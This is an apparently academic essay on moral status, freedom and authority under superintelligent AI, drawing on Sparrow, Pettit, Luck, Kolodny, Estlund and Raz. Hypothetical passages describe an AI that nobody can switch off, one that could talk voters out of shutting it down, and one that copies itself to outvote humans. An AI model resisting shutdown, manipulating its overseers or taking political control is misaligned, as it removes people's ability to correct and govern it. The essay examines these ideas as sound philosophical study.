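Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, thought the danger was greater than Agar allowed. He found higher beings easy enough to imagine. If they were telepathic, or lived for hundreds of centuries, they would have interests that we lack, and these could create a new threshold of moral status. Even on a Kantian view, they might set the standard for what counts as reasoning. We don't treat children as full persons, although they can give some reasons. Similarly, a creature that lived for 100,000 years might think of us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long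 enough to reason properly.

Above all, Sparrow doubted that post-persons would respect any rights we had, since humans abuse animals even though they know that the animals' suffering matters. Assuming a benevolent superintelligence removes this last worry but not the others, because a machine could care about us and still honestly conclude that our interests counted for less than its own.

### From enhanced humans to machines

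Humans can feel pain and keep promises before they are enhanced. A machine might be able to do neither, so parts of the debate about enhanced humans don't carry over. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that AI systems might be conscious without feeling good or bad. On DeGrazia's view, a machine without feeling would have no claims on anyone, however intelligent it was. If machines could feel, the same kind of view might favour them heavily. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, warn that basing moral standing on feeling could lead to an ethics in which the interests of AI systems outweigh ours.

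Views based on reason apply to machines more easily. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine could have the two capacities Rawls required, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, without feeling anything. They don't think current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will unless somebody designs them to.

A machine that qualified would have the same status as a human, and it would not need to be superintelligent to qualify. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that we should treat it exactly like a human, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing and why they cooperate. Their argument therefore supports equal status for such machines, but gives no reason to rank a more capable machine above us.

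Agar's inductive argument is harder to apply to a machine. In his examples, each step up adds a capacity and keeps the earlier ones, so sheep have feeling, and persons have both feeling and reason. A superintelligence without feeling would surpass persons in reason but lack a capacity that sheep and persons share, and a pattern drawn from rocks, sheep and people doesn't show where it would rank.

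*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* contains an argument about uncertainty that has a similar problem. Suppose a rescuer can save either an ordinary human or an enhanced human, but not both, and doesn't know whether the enhanced human has higher moral status or the same status. The argument concludes that the rescuer should save the enhanced human, because only saving the ordinary one could be wrong. This works only if the enhanced human can't have lower status. A machine might have no moral status at all, so applying the argument to machines could mean letting a person die to save an object.

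### Three routes to superhuman status

Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than we do. It might have much more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for pleasure, reason or friendship. But Schwitzgebel finds it plausible here too that everyone above some threshold counts equally, since we don't give people with strong emotions more consideration than placid people. Superhuman beings would then only be our equals, unless they had so much of the capacity that the difference became one of kind. Or they might remain our formal equals but have so much more to gain or lose that they usually came first.

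The extreme case is the "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from every sacrifice than others lose that maximising total well-being would mean giving it everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick invented it in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such beings could exist as software. They distinguish a "super-beneficiary", which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries because the idea of super-patients is more controversial.

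A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. It might also need very little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Many people who reject utilitarianism would find that difference hard to ignore when sharing out scarce energy, even if they thought it wrong to kill anyone.

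Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which the machines get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the rest. This would be nearly perfect by utilitarian standards. They think it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would create enormous wealth. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) suggests that our sympathies may change if the utility monster starts out in terrible suffering. Helping it would then look more like mercy, so our dislike of the original monster may partly reflect how well off we imagine it already is.

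Schwitzgebel's second route is more mysterious. Just as a sea turtle can feel but will never understand cryptocurrency or obey a moral rule, humans may lack some further property, which he calls Z, that would give its possessors a higher standing. If moral status has several sources, there is no particular reason to believe that humans have all of them. This possibility is hard to refute and just as hard to act on. Any aristocracy could claim a special quality that commoners were unable to appreciate, and until someone can say more about Z, we cannot tell a being that has it from one that only claims to.

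The third route arises when it is unclear how many individuals there are. Individual rights are a good defence against utility monsters, since they forbid taking a person's kidney just because somebody else would get more pleasure from it. But Schwitzgebel points out in *Strange Intelligence* (2026) that rights need separate, countable people to hold them. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again.

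Suppose a village has 99 human voters and one AI resident, and the AI splits into a hundred copies the night before a vote about the school. The copies now have 100 of the 199 votes. Soon after the vote, they merge into a single resident who remembers voting a hundred times. It seems fair to count the AI as one voter in the election.

But if the copies can feel and somebody tortures them all while they are separate, a hundred victims are in pain, and counting them as one seems callous. If 99 copies instead stop running an hour after the split and the last one survives, very little is lost except an hour of separate experience. If they stop after twenty years apart, with different jobs and friends, the loss is much more like 99 deaths. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no single right number. We might treat the being as one person for some purposes and give it greater weight for others, which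 would be a partly superhuman status.

On the "multiple occupancy" view of personal identity, a person who is going to split is already several people sharing one body. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, show that combining this view with the aim of maximising total well-being creates a new kind of utility monster. If the village AI was already a hundred people before it split, every pleasure it had on the day before the election would count a hundred times.

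Limits on copying would only partly solve the problem. *New in Draft*, an excerpt from the *Strange Intelligence* paper, notes that if each AI person could split only once a year, their numbers could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. Making each copy wait seven years for the vote would only postpone the political trouble. Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules people would adopt if they could copy themselves, and suggest that whoever made the copies might have to share one vote with them. That seems fair just after one person splits into a hundred, but much less fair twenty years later, when each of them has a separate life and still only a hundredth of a vote.

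### Status and command

A higher moral status would not give a being the right to command. Moral status determines what others owe a being, while a right to command is a right to make decisions that bind others. If a machine did nothing but feel far more bliss than any human could, a utilitarian might give it priority for electricity, but its bliss would not give it the right to set taxes. A machine might claim the right to rule because it made better decisions, but that claim would rest on its judgement and would be no weaker if the machine felt nothing and had no moral status.

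Our control over sheep doesn't show that higher status brings authority, because a sheep that jumps a fence hasn't broken any duty to obey the farmer. At most, our higher status permits us to use sheep. Humans, unlike sheep, can have obligations, but they can also understand and dispute the reasons for them, so anyone who claims a right to their obedience, even a higher being, has to justify it.

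Sparrow reports Buchanan's suggestion that post-persons might build a form of social cooperation in which ordinary people couldn't take part, and so acquire extra civil and political rights. But those rights would come from their ability to take part, not from mattering more, just as a pilot's right to fly comes from being able to land the plane. A being with more at stake in a decision might reasonably ask for more say in it, but having more say wouldn't entitle it to command others.

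Machines with the same moral status as people may threaten human self-government more than machines with a higher status. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had the same political rights as people and multiplied until they were the great majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, even if none of them mattered more than a human being.

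## Would people be free under a benevolent superintelligence?

A superintelligence could have power over people without having a right to command them. It might be able to stop anyone from doing almost anything, but be too kind ever to do so. Whether people would be free under such a machine depends on whether freedom requires only that nobody interferes with them, or also that nobody is able to.

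### The doorkeeper

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares three ideas of freedom. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants. The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that, under this definition, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought a person is free if, and only if, other people leave all his options open, including those he doesn't want.

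Pettit agrees about the doors but adds a doorkeeper, who can shut any of them whenever he likes. Even if he never shuts one, people go through only because he lets them. Pettit therefore holds that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has such power over a person, whether or not they use it. Philosophers call this view republican because it goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. A modern example of domination is an employee whose boss has always let her say what she likes but could sack her for her political opinions. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) adds the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her despite his goodwill.

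An admirer of Berlin might reply that Nora has lost nothing if Torvald never says no. One answer is that dependent people take care not to displease whoever has power over them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of someone who showers a bad-tempered spouse with praise to keep the peace. Sparrow likewise expects that people would pander to a superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to please their owners. But this answer gets weaker as the master gets more reliable. If people knew that the machine never took offence, they wouldn't need to flatter it, but they would still need its permission to do as they pleased. Republicans, unlike followers of Berlin, think that this alone would make them unfree.

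### When does power dominate?

Sparrow uses Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit says we interfere with someone when we remove one of their options, attach a penalty to it, or mislead them about it. A machine would interfere with a man if it talked him out of emigrating to Canada by lying about the climate there, but not if it told him the truth and he changed his mind.

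Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will and nothing forces the holder to respect other people's interests as those people see them. Even a wise and fair decision can therefore be an exercise of arbitrary power. Interference can leave a person free if that person controls it. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drinks cupboard. If the alcoholic asked for the lock and can have the key back next week, the friend is interfering with him but not dominating him.

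The choices that matter most are those Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as what to say, whom to associate with, where to live and what work to do. Someone who controls only the office music has some power over his colleagues, but hardly enough to make them unfree.

Every government interferes in choices like these, so republicans have to explain how anyone can be free under one. Their answer, in Pettit's version, is that a government's power stops being arbitrary when the people it affects can effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow calls such power "hostage to reason". The government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they can check it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Pettit holds that effective contestation requires elections, independent courts, a free press and the right to protest.

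Some decisions will still go against some citizens. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", a man who learns that the state will build a prison behind his house should have good reason to think this was just bad luck, and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. He could be sure that a benevolent superintelligence bore him no malice, but that may not be enough to pass the test. Pettit thinks that citizens have no grounds for resentment because they share control of the system equally with everyone else, and under the machine the man would have no share of control.

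Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge freedom between individuals. People are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that another's power to interfere might inspire. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a shy man who blushes in front of his neighbours may be free, while a slave who stares defiantly at his master is not.

### Sparrow's pets

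Sparrow applies all this to superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nothing has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their important choices.
2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in those choices.
3. This power would be arbitrary unless people could check it.
4. People could not check it, because a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
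5. A superintelligence would therefore make people unfree, even if it were friendly.
6. People have strong reason to want to be free, and so they have strong reason not to create one.

Sparrow thinks that making AI friendly would not help, because his premises do not depend on the machine's motives. The weakest premise is that people could not restrain the machine. Sparrow does not argue for this, but takes it from writers on the dangers of AI, for whom he says it is an article of faith. He can fairly use it against people who want to make AI friendly because they expect to be unable to control it. But someone who thinks that people could control a superintelligence has no reason to accept his conclusion.

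Sparrow considers three objections. One is that a friendly machine would interfere only when it was in our interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that acting in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist. Suppose the machine closed a climbing club because its members would live longer if they took up gardening instead and would enjoy it just as much. The machine might be right, but members who disagreed would have no way to make it reconsider.

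Another objection is that the machine might merely carry out our wishes, acting as an executive rather than a legislature, an idea Sparrow associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sparrow partly agrees, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But citizens can dismiss an ordinary executive. If a civil service obeyed parliament only because it chose to, and nobody could replace it, the civil service would be the real government.

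The hardest objection is that engineers might build a machine that would never want to harm us. Sparrow answers that the machine could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would still be at its mercy. He then allows that people would stay free if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because even a machine designed that way could harm us if it wanted to. If that is enough for domination, no design of its motives could make people free. If not, a sufficiently good guarantee would preserve their freedom, and the problem would be one of engineering. Sparrow admits that such a machine pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits.

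Sparrow also gives practical reasons for doubting the guarantee. People probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence, and a machine with fixed motives might hold on to an idea of our interests that we no longer shared. If a machine had learned in 1950 what was good for women and could never revise that view, its guardianship would have been alarming by 1980. Sparrow also wonders whether something that can't have certain desires is an agent, but this is less persuasive. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents.

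Another reply is that machines can't dominate anyone because they have no will. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have used similar reasoning to argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination. Algorithms leave officials less discretion and don't get hungry, proud or cross. This is plausible for a program that calculates parking fines. But Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues its goals in changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them. By that standard a state or a company can dominate people, and so could a superintelligence, whether or not it was conscious. Sparks and Jayaram also attach a condition to their argument. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, they want citizens to have equal influence over the bank's officials so that customers can challenge the results.

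### A switch and a genie

Imagine a country that puts an AI system in charge of its public services. The system closes roads, refuses building permits and fines people for putting out their rubbish on the wrong day. Residents complain about it constantly. They can appeal to human judges, who often overrule it, and they can vote to switch it off. Last year they switched it off for a month to make sure they still could.

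This system can interfere in people's choices and does so every day, including in important choices such as where to live and how to earn a living. But its power isn't arbitrary, because it has to answer challenges and can lose its position. By Pettit's conditions, it interferes with people without dominating them.

The country next door has a far more capable machine, which grants its people's wishes. It has never closed a road or fined anyone. However, nobody can switch it off, and it could block any choice its people make. Only its own goodwill holds it back, so its power is arbitrary, and it dominates them without interfering. By Berlin's theory, these people are freer than their neighbors, but by Pettit's they are less free.

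The genie would also have to govern more than it seems to, because people's wishes conflict. If a farmer wishes for rain on the day his neighbour wishes for dry weather for a wedding, the machine must decide whose wish to grant, and the loser has nowhere to appeal.

The first country's freedom depends on whether its residents could use the switch in practice. If the hospitals could no longer run without the system, or if it could talk voters out of any plan to turn it off, the residents would be in much the same position as their neighbours. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that it is unclear which institution to reform when the power comes from the gap in ability.

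It also matters who holds the switch. If only the manufacturer can use it, the residents depend on the manufacturer's goodwill instead of the machine's. If the people hold it together, some critics say, the people collectively will dominate each individual. Pettit replies that citizens who check a government are more like a team with a few set plans than a body that can decide to do anything. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists. The reply works as long as the rules actually limit what the team can do. If a majority could vote to make the machine harass a minority, human control of the switch would not make that minority any freer.

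### Should we wish that God did not exist?

In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that people would want to be "the family pet". Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, thinks a lot depends on whether Wozniak or Sparrow is right. People board planes despite the small risk of a crash because they hope to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking in which everyone was released after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board whatever the odds. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be a bad outcome, there is no need to estimate the chances of getting one.

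Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the machine with God. This God must be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine, but he need not be the God of any scripture, who might raise complications. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes one such God, who is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free, and whose goodness follows from his knowledge and freedom.

Sparrow's points all seem to apply to God too. God could interfere in anyone's choices. He would do so only for good reasons, but Sparrow doesn't accept that defense of a benevolent dictator. God might ask for our views before flooding the world, but we couldn't remove him if he ignored them, and we couldn't look him in the eye as an equal. So if people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they should not want God to exist either. Luck adds that Pettit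 once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could run a state without domination, though Pettit may not have meant it literally.

Some atheists would happily accept that conclusion. Luck suggests that the others give up the idea that people should want to be completely free. In one of Luck's imagined futures, people use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful. They attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts, and the machine can't stop them because it can't act against their interests. The other future is the same, except that the machine steps in before the attack. The second machine dominates humanity, yet the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible under a power that would interfere only when that was right.

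Parents are a more familiar example. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that raising children without any domination would mean sacrificing more important things, including intimacy. Luck also accepts that interference has drawbacks. It would be wrong to step in whenever a parent scolded a child a little too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

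These examples show that domination can sometimes be better than the alternative, but they do less to show that people should welcome a superintelligence. In both imagined futures, a superintelligence helps to create the technologies that corrupt people. Luck doesn't compare them with a future in which nobody builds the machine and the aliens are left in peace. Parental power normally ends when the child grows up, and until then a court can take the child away from a cruel home. A superintelligence's power over people would not end that way, and no court would have authority over it. Luck also grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

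The comparison with God has a similar limit. It shows that if God's power over us would be no misfortune, being in a superior's power can't always be a decisive objection. But nobody is deciding whether to create God, whereas Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Just as an adult may be glad to have had a loving, overbearing mother and still not want another, a believer could be grateful for God and see no reason to create a second almighty being.

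Unlike God, a superintelligent ruler would be made by people. If a company switched on a machine that nobody could stop, it would be deciding the future of billions of people who had no say. That would itself be an exercise of arbitrary power by some people over others. Swinburne's God is also good by nature, whereas a machine would be good only if its builders had succeeded, and nobody could correct it if they had made a mistake.

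Luck ends the paper by asking whether we should want there to be no wise and benevolent aliens who could interfere with us if they chose, and finds such a wish suspiciously self-centred. That seems right, but we would discover the aliens, not make them, and Luck doesn't claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good. For Luck, the real question is whether a superintelligence would be "the right kind of agent", one that tried to give people as much freedom as it rightly could. Luck isn't particularly confident that it would be, but hopes not to begrudge its existence if it were.

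Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, provided the benefits are spectacular and people recognise the prospect as a threat and not a promise. He can accept Luck's examples because he needs to claim only that losing freedom is a serious loss, not that it outweighs everything else. Luck denies that losing freedom to the right kind of agent would make the outcome bad, but seems to grant Sparrow most of what he needs by weighing each act of interference against how much freedom it takes away.

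### Beneath a person or beneath a machine?

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what people object to. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the main trouble is inferiority. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, explains Kolodny's view that every human being has a claim not to stand beneath another in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard, with slavery and caste as the worst examples. Pettit calls this ideal non-subordination. In Kolodny's view, inequalities of power matter less, or not at all, when people can easily escape them or have an equal say in how others use the power.

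Kolodny also argues that non-domination is impossible to achieve. Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, explains that other people can always interfere with us, at least by acting together. For example, any six of a man's neighbours could overpower him if they chose, and no law could remove that ability.

Pettit answered Kolodny in a paper for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026. He distinguishes between an existing agent that could interfere with a person and the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Six neighbours who have never thought of acting together don't dominate anyone, but the customers in a café full of racists dominate a black visitor if each of them knows that the others would back him up. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that nobody has built doesn't dominate anyone, though people may reasonably worry about it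 in proportion to its likelihood. Once it existed, knew its own power and was beyond anyone's control, it would dominate people however unlikely it was to turn against them.

The two ideals have very different implications for superior machines. Kolodny thinks that only an individual human being can be someone's superior in the relevant sense, and that ranking a person below a collective body such as a state is a kind of category mistake. He wasn't writing about AI, but the same restriction would exclude machines, so people might live entirely in a machine's power without being subordinate to it.

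On Kolodny's account, superior power doesn't subordinate anyone until the stronger party uses or endorses it, or the weaker party submits. Pettit points out that Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, could therefore solve his wife Nora's problem by being entirely goodwilled and regretting the power that the law gives him. Nora could also solve it herself by refusing to feel submissive, which comes close to blaming her if she fails. Pettit's ideal of non-domination instead requires something that limits Torvald's power, such as a change in the law. A benevolent superintelligence that regretted its power would be in the position of the reformed Torvald. People would have no complaint against it under Kolodny's ideal, but their complaint would remain under Pettit's.

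Kolodny's view fits how people often feel. Drivers stop at a red light without feeling humiliated, but may bristle when a policeman waves them down. They might resent a superintelligence less than a human ruler with half its power. Kolodny also accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though he thinks inferiority to another person is the more obvious wrong. Still, non-subordination alone seems to leave out too much, because it gives little reason to object to a world in which people could never again reverse a decision about their own lives, as long as no human had made it. Restricting the concern to human superiors would also be harder to defend if some machines turned out to be persons, since they could then be people's superiors in the fullest sense.

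Non-subordination is more useful for judging the people who control a machine. Kolodny observes that the state is ultimately other people, and the same may be true of an AI system. If a dozen executives gave the system its instructions, everyone else would be subordinate to them, however gently the system treated people.

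## Would making better decisions give a machine the right to rule?

People who could not stop a machine might still have no duty to obey it. They would have that duty only if the machine had a right to command them, which philosophers call legitimate authority. A man has no duty to obey a mugger who can make him hand over his wallet, or a financial columnist who may know better than he does how to invest his money. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, describes authority as the power to impose duties on others at will, sometimes even by mistake. If a government with authority sets income tax slightly too high, citizens still have to pay it.

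### The rule of those who know

Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. The argument behind the comparison is short:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than everyone else which decisions those are.
3. Therefore, those people should rule.

The philosopher David Estlund coined the name "epistocracy" for rule by those who know most. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training. John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version in 1861, with extra votes for people whose work or education suggested better judgement, such as foremen, bankers and graduates, but not enough for them to overrule everyone else. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compared voters to a jury. A defendant could fairly complain if the jurors had slept through the trial, and Brennan thinks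 citizens have a similar complaint against voters who impose laws on them while knowing nothing about the issues.

Opponents of rule by those who know best usually doubt that anyone could identify the right people. Economists disagree with one another, philosophers have not governed especially well, and graduates have interests of their own. But denying that anyone knows better than anyone else would be rash because, as Viehoff points out, it would leave voters with no sensible way to criticise politicians or choose between candidates.

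In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, don't apply to it.

The argument also requires the machine to be wise about right and wrong, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. Even then, people might doubt that moral questions have correct answers. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss whether experts or the public should choose the values of AI systems. They argue that we could justify imposing what is right if we were certain of it, but that reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. A superintelligence might be certain, but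 the people it ruled would be no more certain than before unless they could follow its reasons.

### Crowds and guardians

One defence of democracy is that large groups decide better than experts. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gives this claim some support. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right. A majority of 101 voters will then be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time. In theory, an electorate of millions could therefore choose as well as any superintelligence.

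Real voters read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out as the theorem requires. Steingrüber and Baum note that weaker versions of the theorem exist, but that experts could use it too, by voting among themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on discussion among people who think differently. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, she holds that such groups outperform individual experts, however capable. That may be true of human experts, but a machine that could listen to the whole discussion and improve on its conclusion would outperform the group. Donahue's definition of AI epistocracy assumes that the machine would do so.

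People know things about their own lives that rulers don't. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* drops the traditional claim that everyone is the best judge of their own interests and argues only that people should take part in deliberations about those interests. This weaker claim could hold even if a machine predicted people's happiness better than they did, because the machine would still need to learn what they cared about. But the claim supports a right to be heard more clearly than a right to decide, since a ruler can ask people what they care about without letting them make the decisions.

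The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the wise "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and a lasting desire to serve the common good, and that we have no good reason to expect anyone to have all three. An expert on nuclear missiles, for example, has no special insight into how many foreign civilians a country can justifiably threaten to kill. A benevolent superintelligence would have all three qualities by assumption, so most of Dahl's critique would not apply to it.

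Two of Dahl's points hold up better. He distinguished between using experts as agents and accepting them as rulers. For example, a patient who trusts her surgeon can still refuse the operation. He also thought people mature by taking responsibility for the decisions they make together, and a wiser guardian would give them less practice at this.

### What makes you boss?

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this knowledge alone gives them the right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" The objection applies equally to a superintelligence, because greater expertise doesn't answer the question. However, it shows only that the argument for epistocracy is incomplete. Brennan could complete it by adding that people have a right to competent government.

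Estlund therefore adds that nobody may impose a basic political arrangement on people unless its justification is acceptable to all "qualified" (roughly, all reasonable) points of view. Rule by the educated fails this test because a reasonable person could suspect that educated people share hidden biases.

A reasonable person could also suspect that a machine had picked up biases from the company that trained it. Fifty years of excellent decisions might ease that suspicion but might not overcome a religious objection. If someone believed that only beings with a conscience may judge human beings, accurate economic forecasts would give her no reason to change her mind, and it would be hard to dismiss her as unreasonable. Estlund's requirement could therefore rule out government by machine however well the machine performed. The philosopher Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection would also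 rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) raises a challenge to opponents of epistocracy, including himself. He describes democracy as "symmetrical subjection", in which other people have power over me through the law but I have the same power over them. Epistocracy breaks this symmetry. Perhaps everyone has a right against that, but rights of this kind seem to have limits. We shouldn't normally interfere in other people's choices just because we would choose better, yet we interfere in small children's choices and don't let them vote. Estlund asks why a large enough "competence gap" between adults couldn't justify unequal political power too.

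He adds that a vote is never just a decision about the voter's own life. A man who refuses to take his medicine risks his own health, but if he votes to close the local clinic, he also risks his neighbours' health. He therefore has a weaker claim to make bad decisions when he votes than when he runs his own life. Estlund believes democrats may be able to meet this challenge but can't ignore it.

The comparison with children is a weaker argument for machine rule than it looks. Estlund says the size of the gap in competence is probably not all that matters, because we may not overrule a fairly competent person merely because somebody else is even better. A six-year-old can't vote because she doesn't understand what an election is for, and she would be no readier to vote if her parents were incompetent too. A superintelligence would widen the gap without making adults any less competent.

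But competence depends on the task. People who could govern a country of farms and mills might be unable to govern one where anyone could design a virus. If machines made the world that much harder to govern, they would help create the incompetence that seemed to justify their rule.

### Equally powerless

Many people value democracy because it treats citizens as equals. Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that this equal treatment also gives citizens a duty to obey democratic laws. Friends who want to remain equals can't let the richest one settle every disagreement. Similarly, citizens keep unequal power out of their dealings with one another by obeying decisions in which nobody had more say than anyone else.

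Like Kolodny's objection to hierarchy, this argument does little to rule out government by machine. Viehoff says it matters that nobody has more say than others, not that everyone has some say, and he notes that tossing a coin could also preserve equality. If a superintelligence governed, all humans would have an equal say because none would have any. In that respect, it might improve on a democracy in which newspaper owners and party donors have more influence than everyone else. The argument would count against the machine only if its makers could steer it, or if people had to live with it as one of their equals. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* argues that accounts of this kind don't succeed on their own, whether they start from valuable relationships between equals or from the badness of unequal power.

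Thomas Christiano's argument from "public equality" is harder to reconcile with rule by machines. He holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Equal votes do this well, since anyone can see that each person has one. If a machine moved money from one town's hospital to another's for reasons nobody could follow, the residents couldn't tell whether it had given their interests equal weight, even if it had.

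Part of Christiano's case for democracy is that human rulers are biased and tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's. A benevolent machine would weaken that part. But Christiano also argues that people should be able to see that they are treated as equals. This demand is based on the limits of what the governed can understand, so it becomes harder to meet as the ruler becomes more intelligent. Viehoff objects that Christiano shows why democratic institutions are valuable, but not why anyone has a duty to obey them. If Viehoff is right, a machine's failure to treat people visibly as equals would be a good reason not to install it, but might not settle whether people should follow its orders.

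### Authority as a service

The most promising argument for a machine's authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he defends his "service conception", which he developed to explain how one person could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. On this view, authority exists to serve the people subject to it. An authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to work out for themselves what to do.

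Viehoff illustrates this with a medical emergency on a plane. A passenger has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't carry out the resuscitation himself but can tell the man in the next seat what to do. The man already has a duty to help. He is much more likely to succeed if he follows instructions than if he guesses, so he ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. If the doctor tells him to press harder, the man shouldn't weigh this against his own hunch that he is pressing hard enough. The instruction replaces his hunch, and Raz calls reasons of this kind "pre-emptive". The doctor's authority is limited to the emergency and doesn't extend to how the man votes.

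A tax authority can work in a similar way. Suppose a woman accepts that she owes something towards roads and schools, but she can't easily calculate her fair share, and her money will achieve little unless others pay too. If paying the tax office's bills brings her closer to her fair share than following her own estimates would, she should pay even in a year when the bill is £40 too high.

Raz thought governments usually have less authority than they claim, because people differ in what they know. An expert pharmacologist, for example, may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. A superintelligence would know more about drugs than the pharmacologist, and more about everyone else's subject too, so its authority could cover nearly everyone on nearly everything. The service conception also doesn't require a ruler to be human, elected or anybody's equal. This makes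 it the best route to legitimate authority for AI, but it faces several obstacles.

Good advice is not the same as an order. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial expert who knows exactly how someone should save for retirement. A client who ignores her may be foolish, but he hasn't disobeyed her, since he was never accountable to her. Raz accepted that expertise gives someone authority only when combined with something else, such as a need to coordinate.

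Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, uses this concession to defend expertise as a basis for authority. Drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, but they don't know which side that is until somebody decides. An order to drive on the left gives them a duty to do so by "triggering" the reason they already had. Peter also thinks an authority must know what it is doing. A flight attendant who panics and shouts random instructions has no legitimate authority, even if they happen to get everyone off a burning plane.

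Peter argues that expertise can settle only so much in politics. On abortion, climate change or social services, both the facts and the values are hard to establish, and people can reasonably dispute what the experts say. They then need another source of authority, such as a procedure they have agreed to accept, just as two people in a dispute might appoint an arbitrator without knowing who is right. This is a good reason for democracy today, but Peter presents it as contingent. A superintelligence could greatly extend what expertise can settle. Peter also thinks that disregarding available expertise can make a government's decisions illegitimate, so a parliament that kept overruling a reliable machine on climate policy might lose some of its authority.

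### Finding the expert

Viehoff identifies another obstacle. An expert's directives can help people only if they can tell who the expert is. Suppose a man gets hard moral questions right 70% of the time, while an expert gets 95% right and a charlatan 40%. If the man is equally likely to pick either adviser and defers to the one he picks, he will be right 67.5% of the time, so he would do better to think for himself.

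People who can't make shoes can still find a good shoemaker, because they can feel whether the shoes fit. Moral experts are harder to identify, because people can check an expert's moral judgements only against their own. A Catholic and a utilitarian who looked at the same record of rulings on abortion and assisted dying would choose different experts. Each might have good reason to obey an expert, but not the same one, and a political authority must have authority over nearly everyone.

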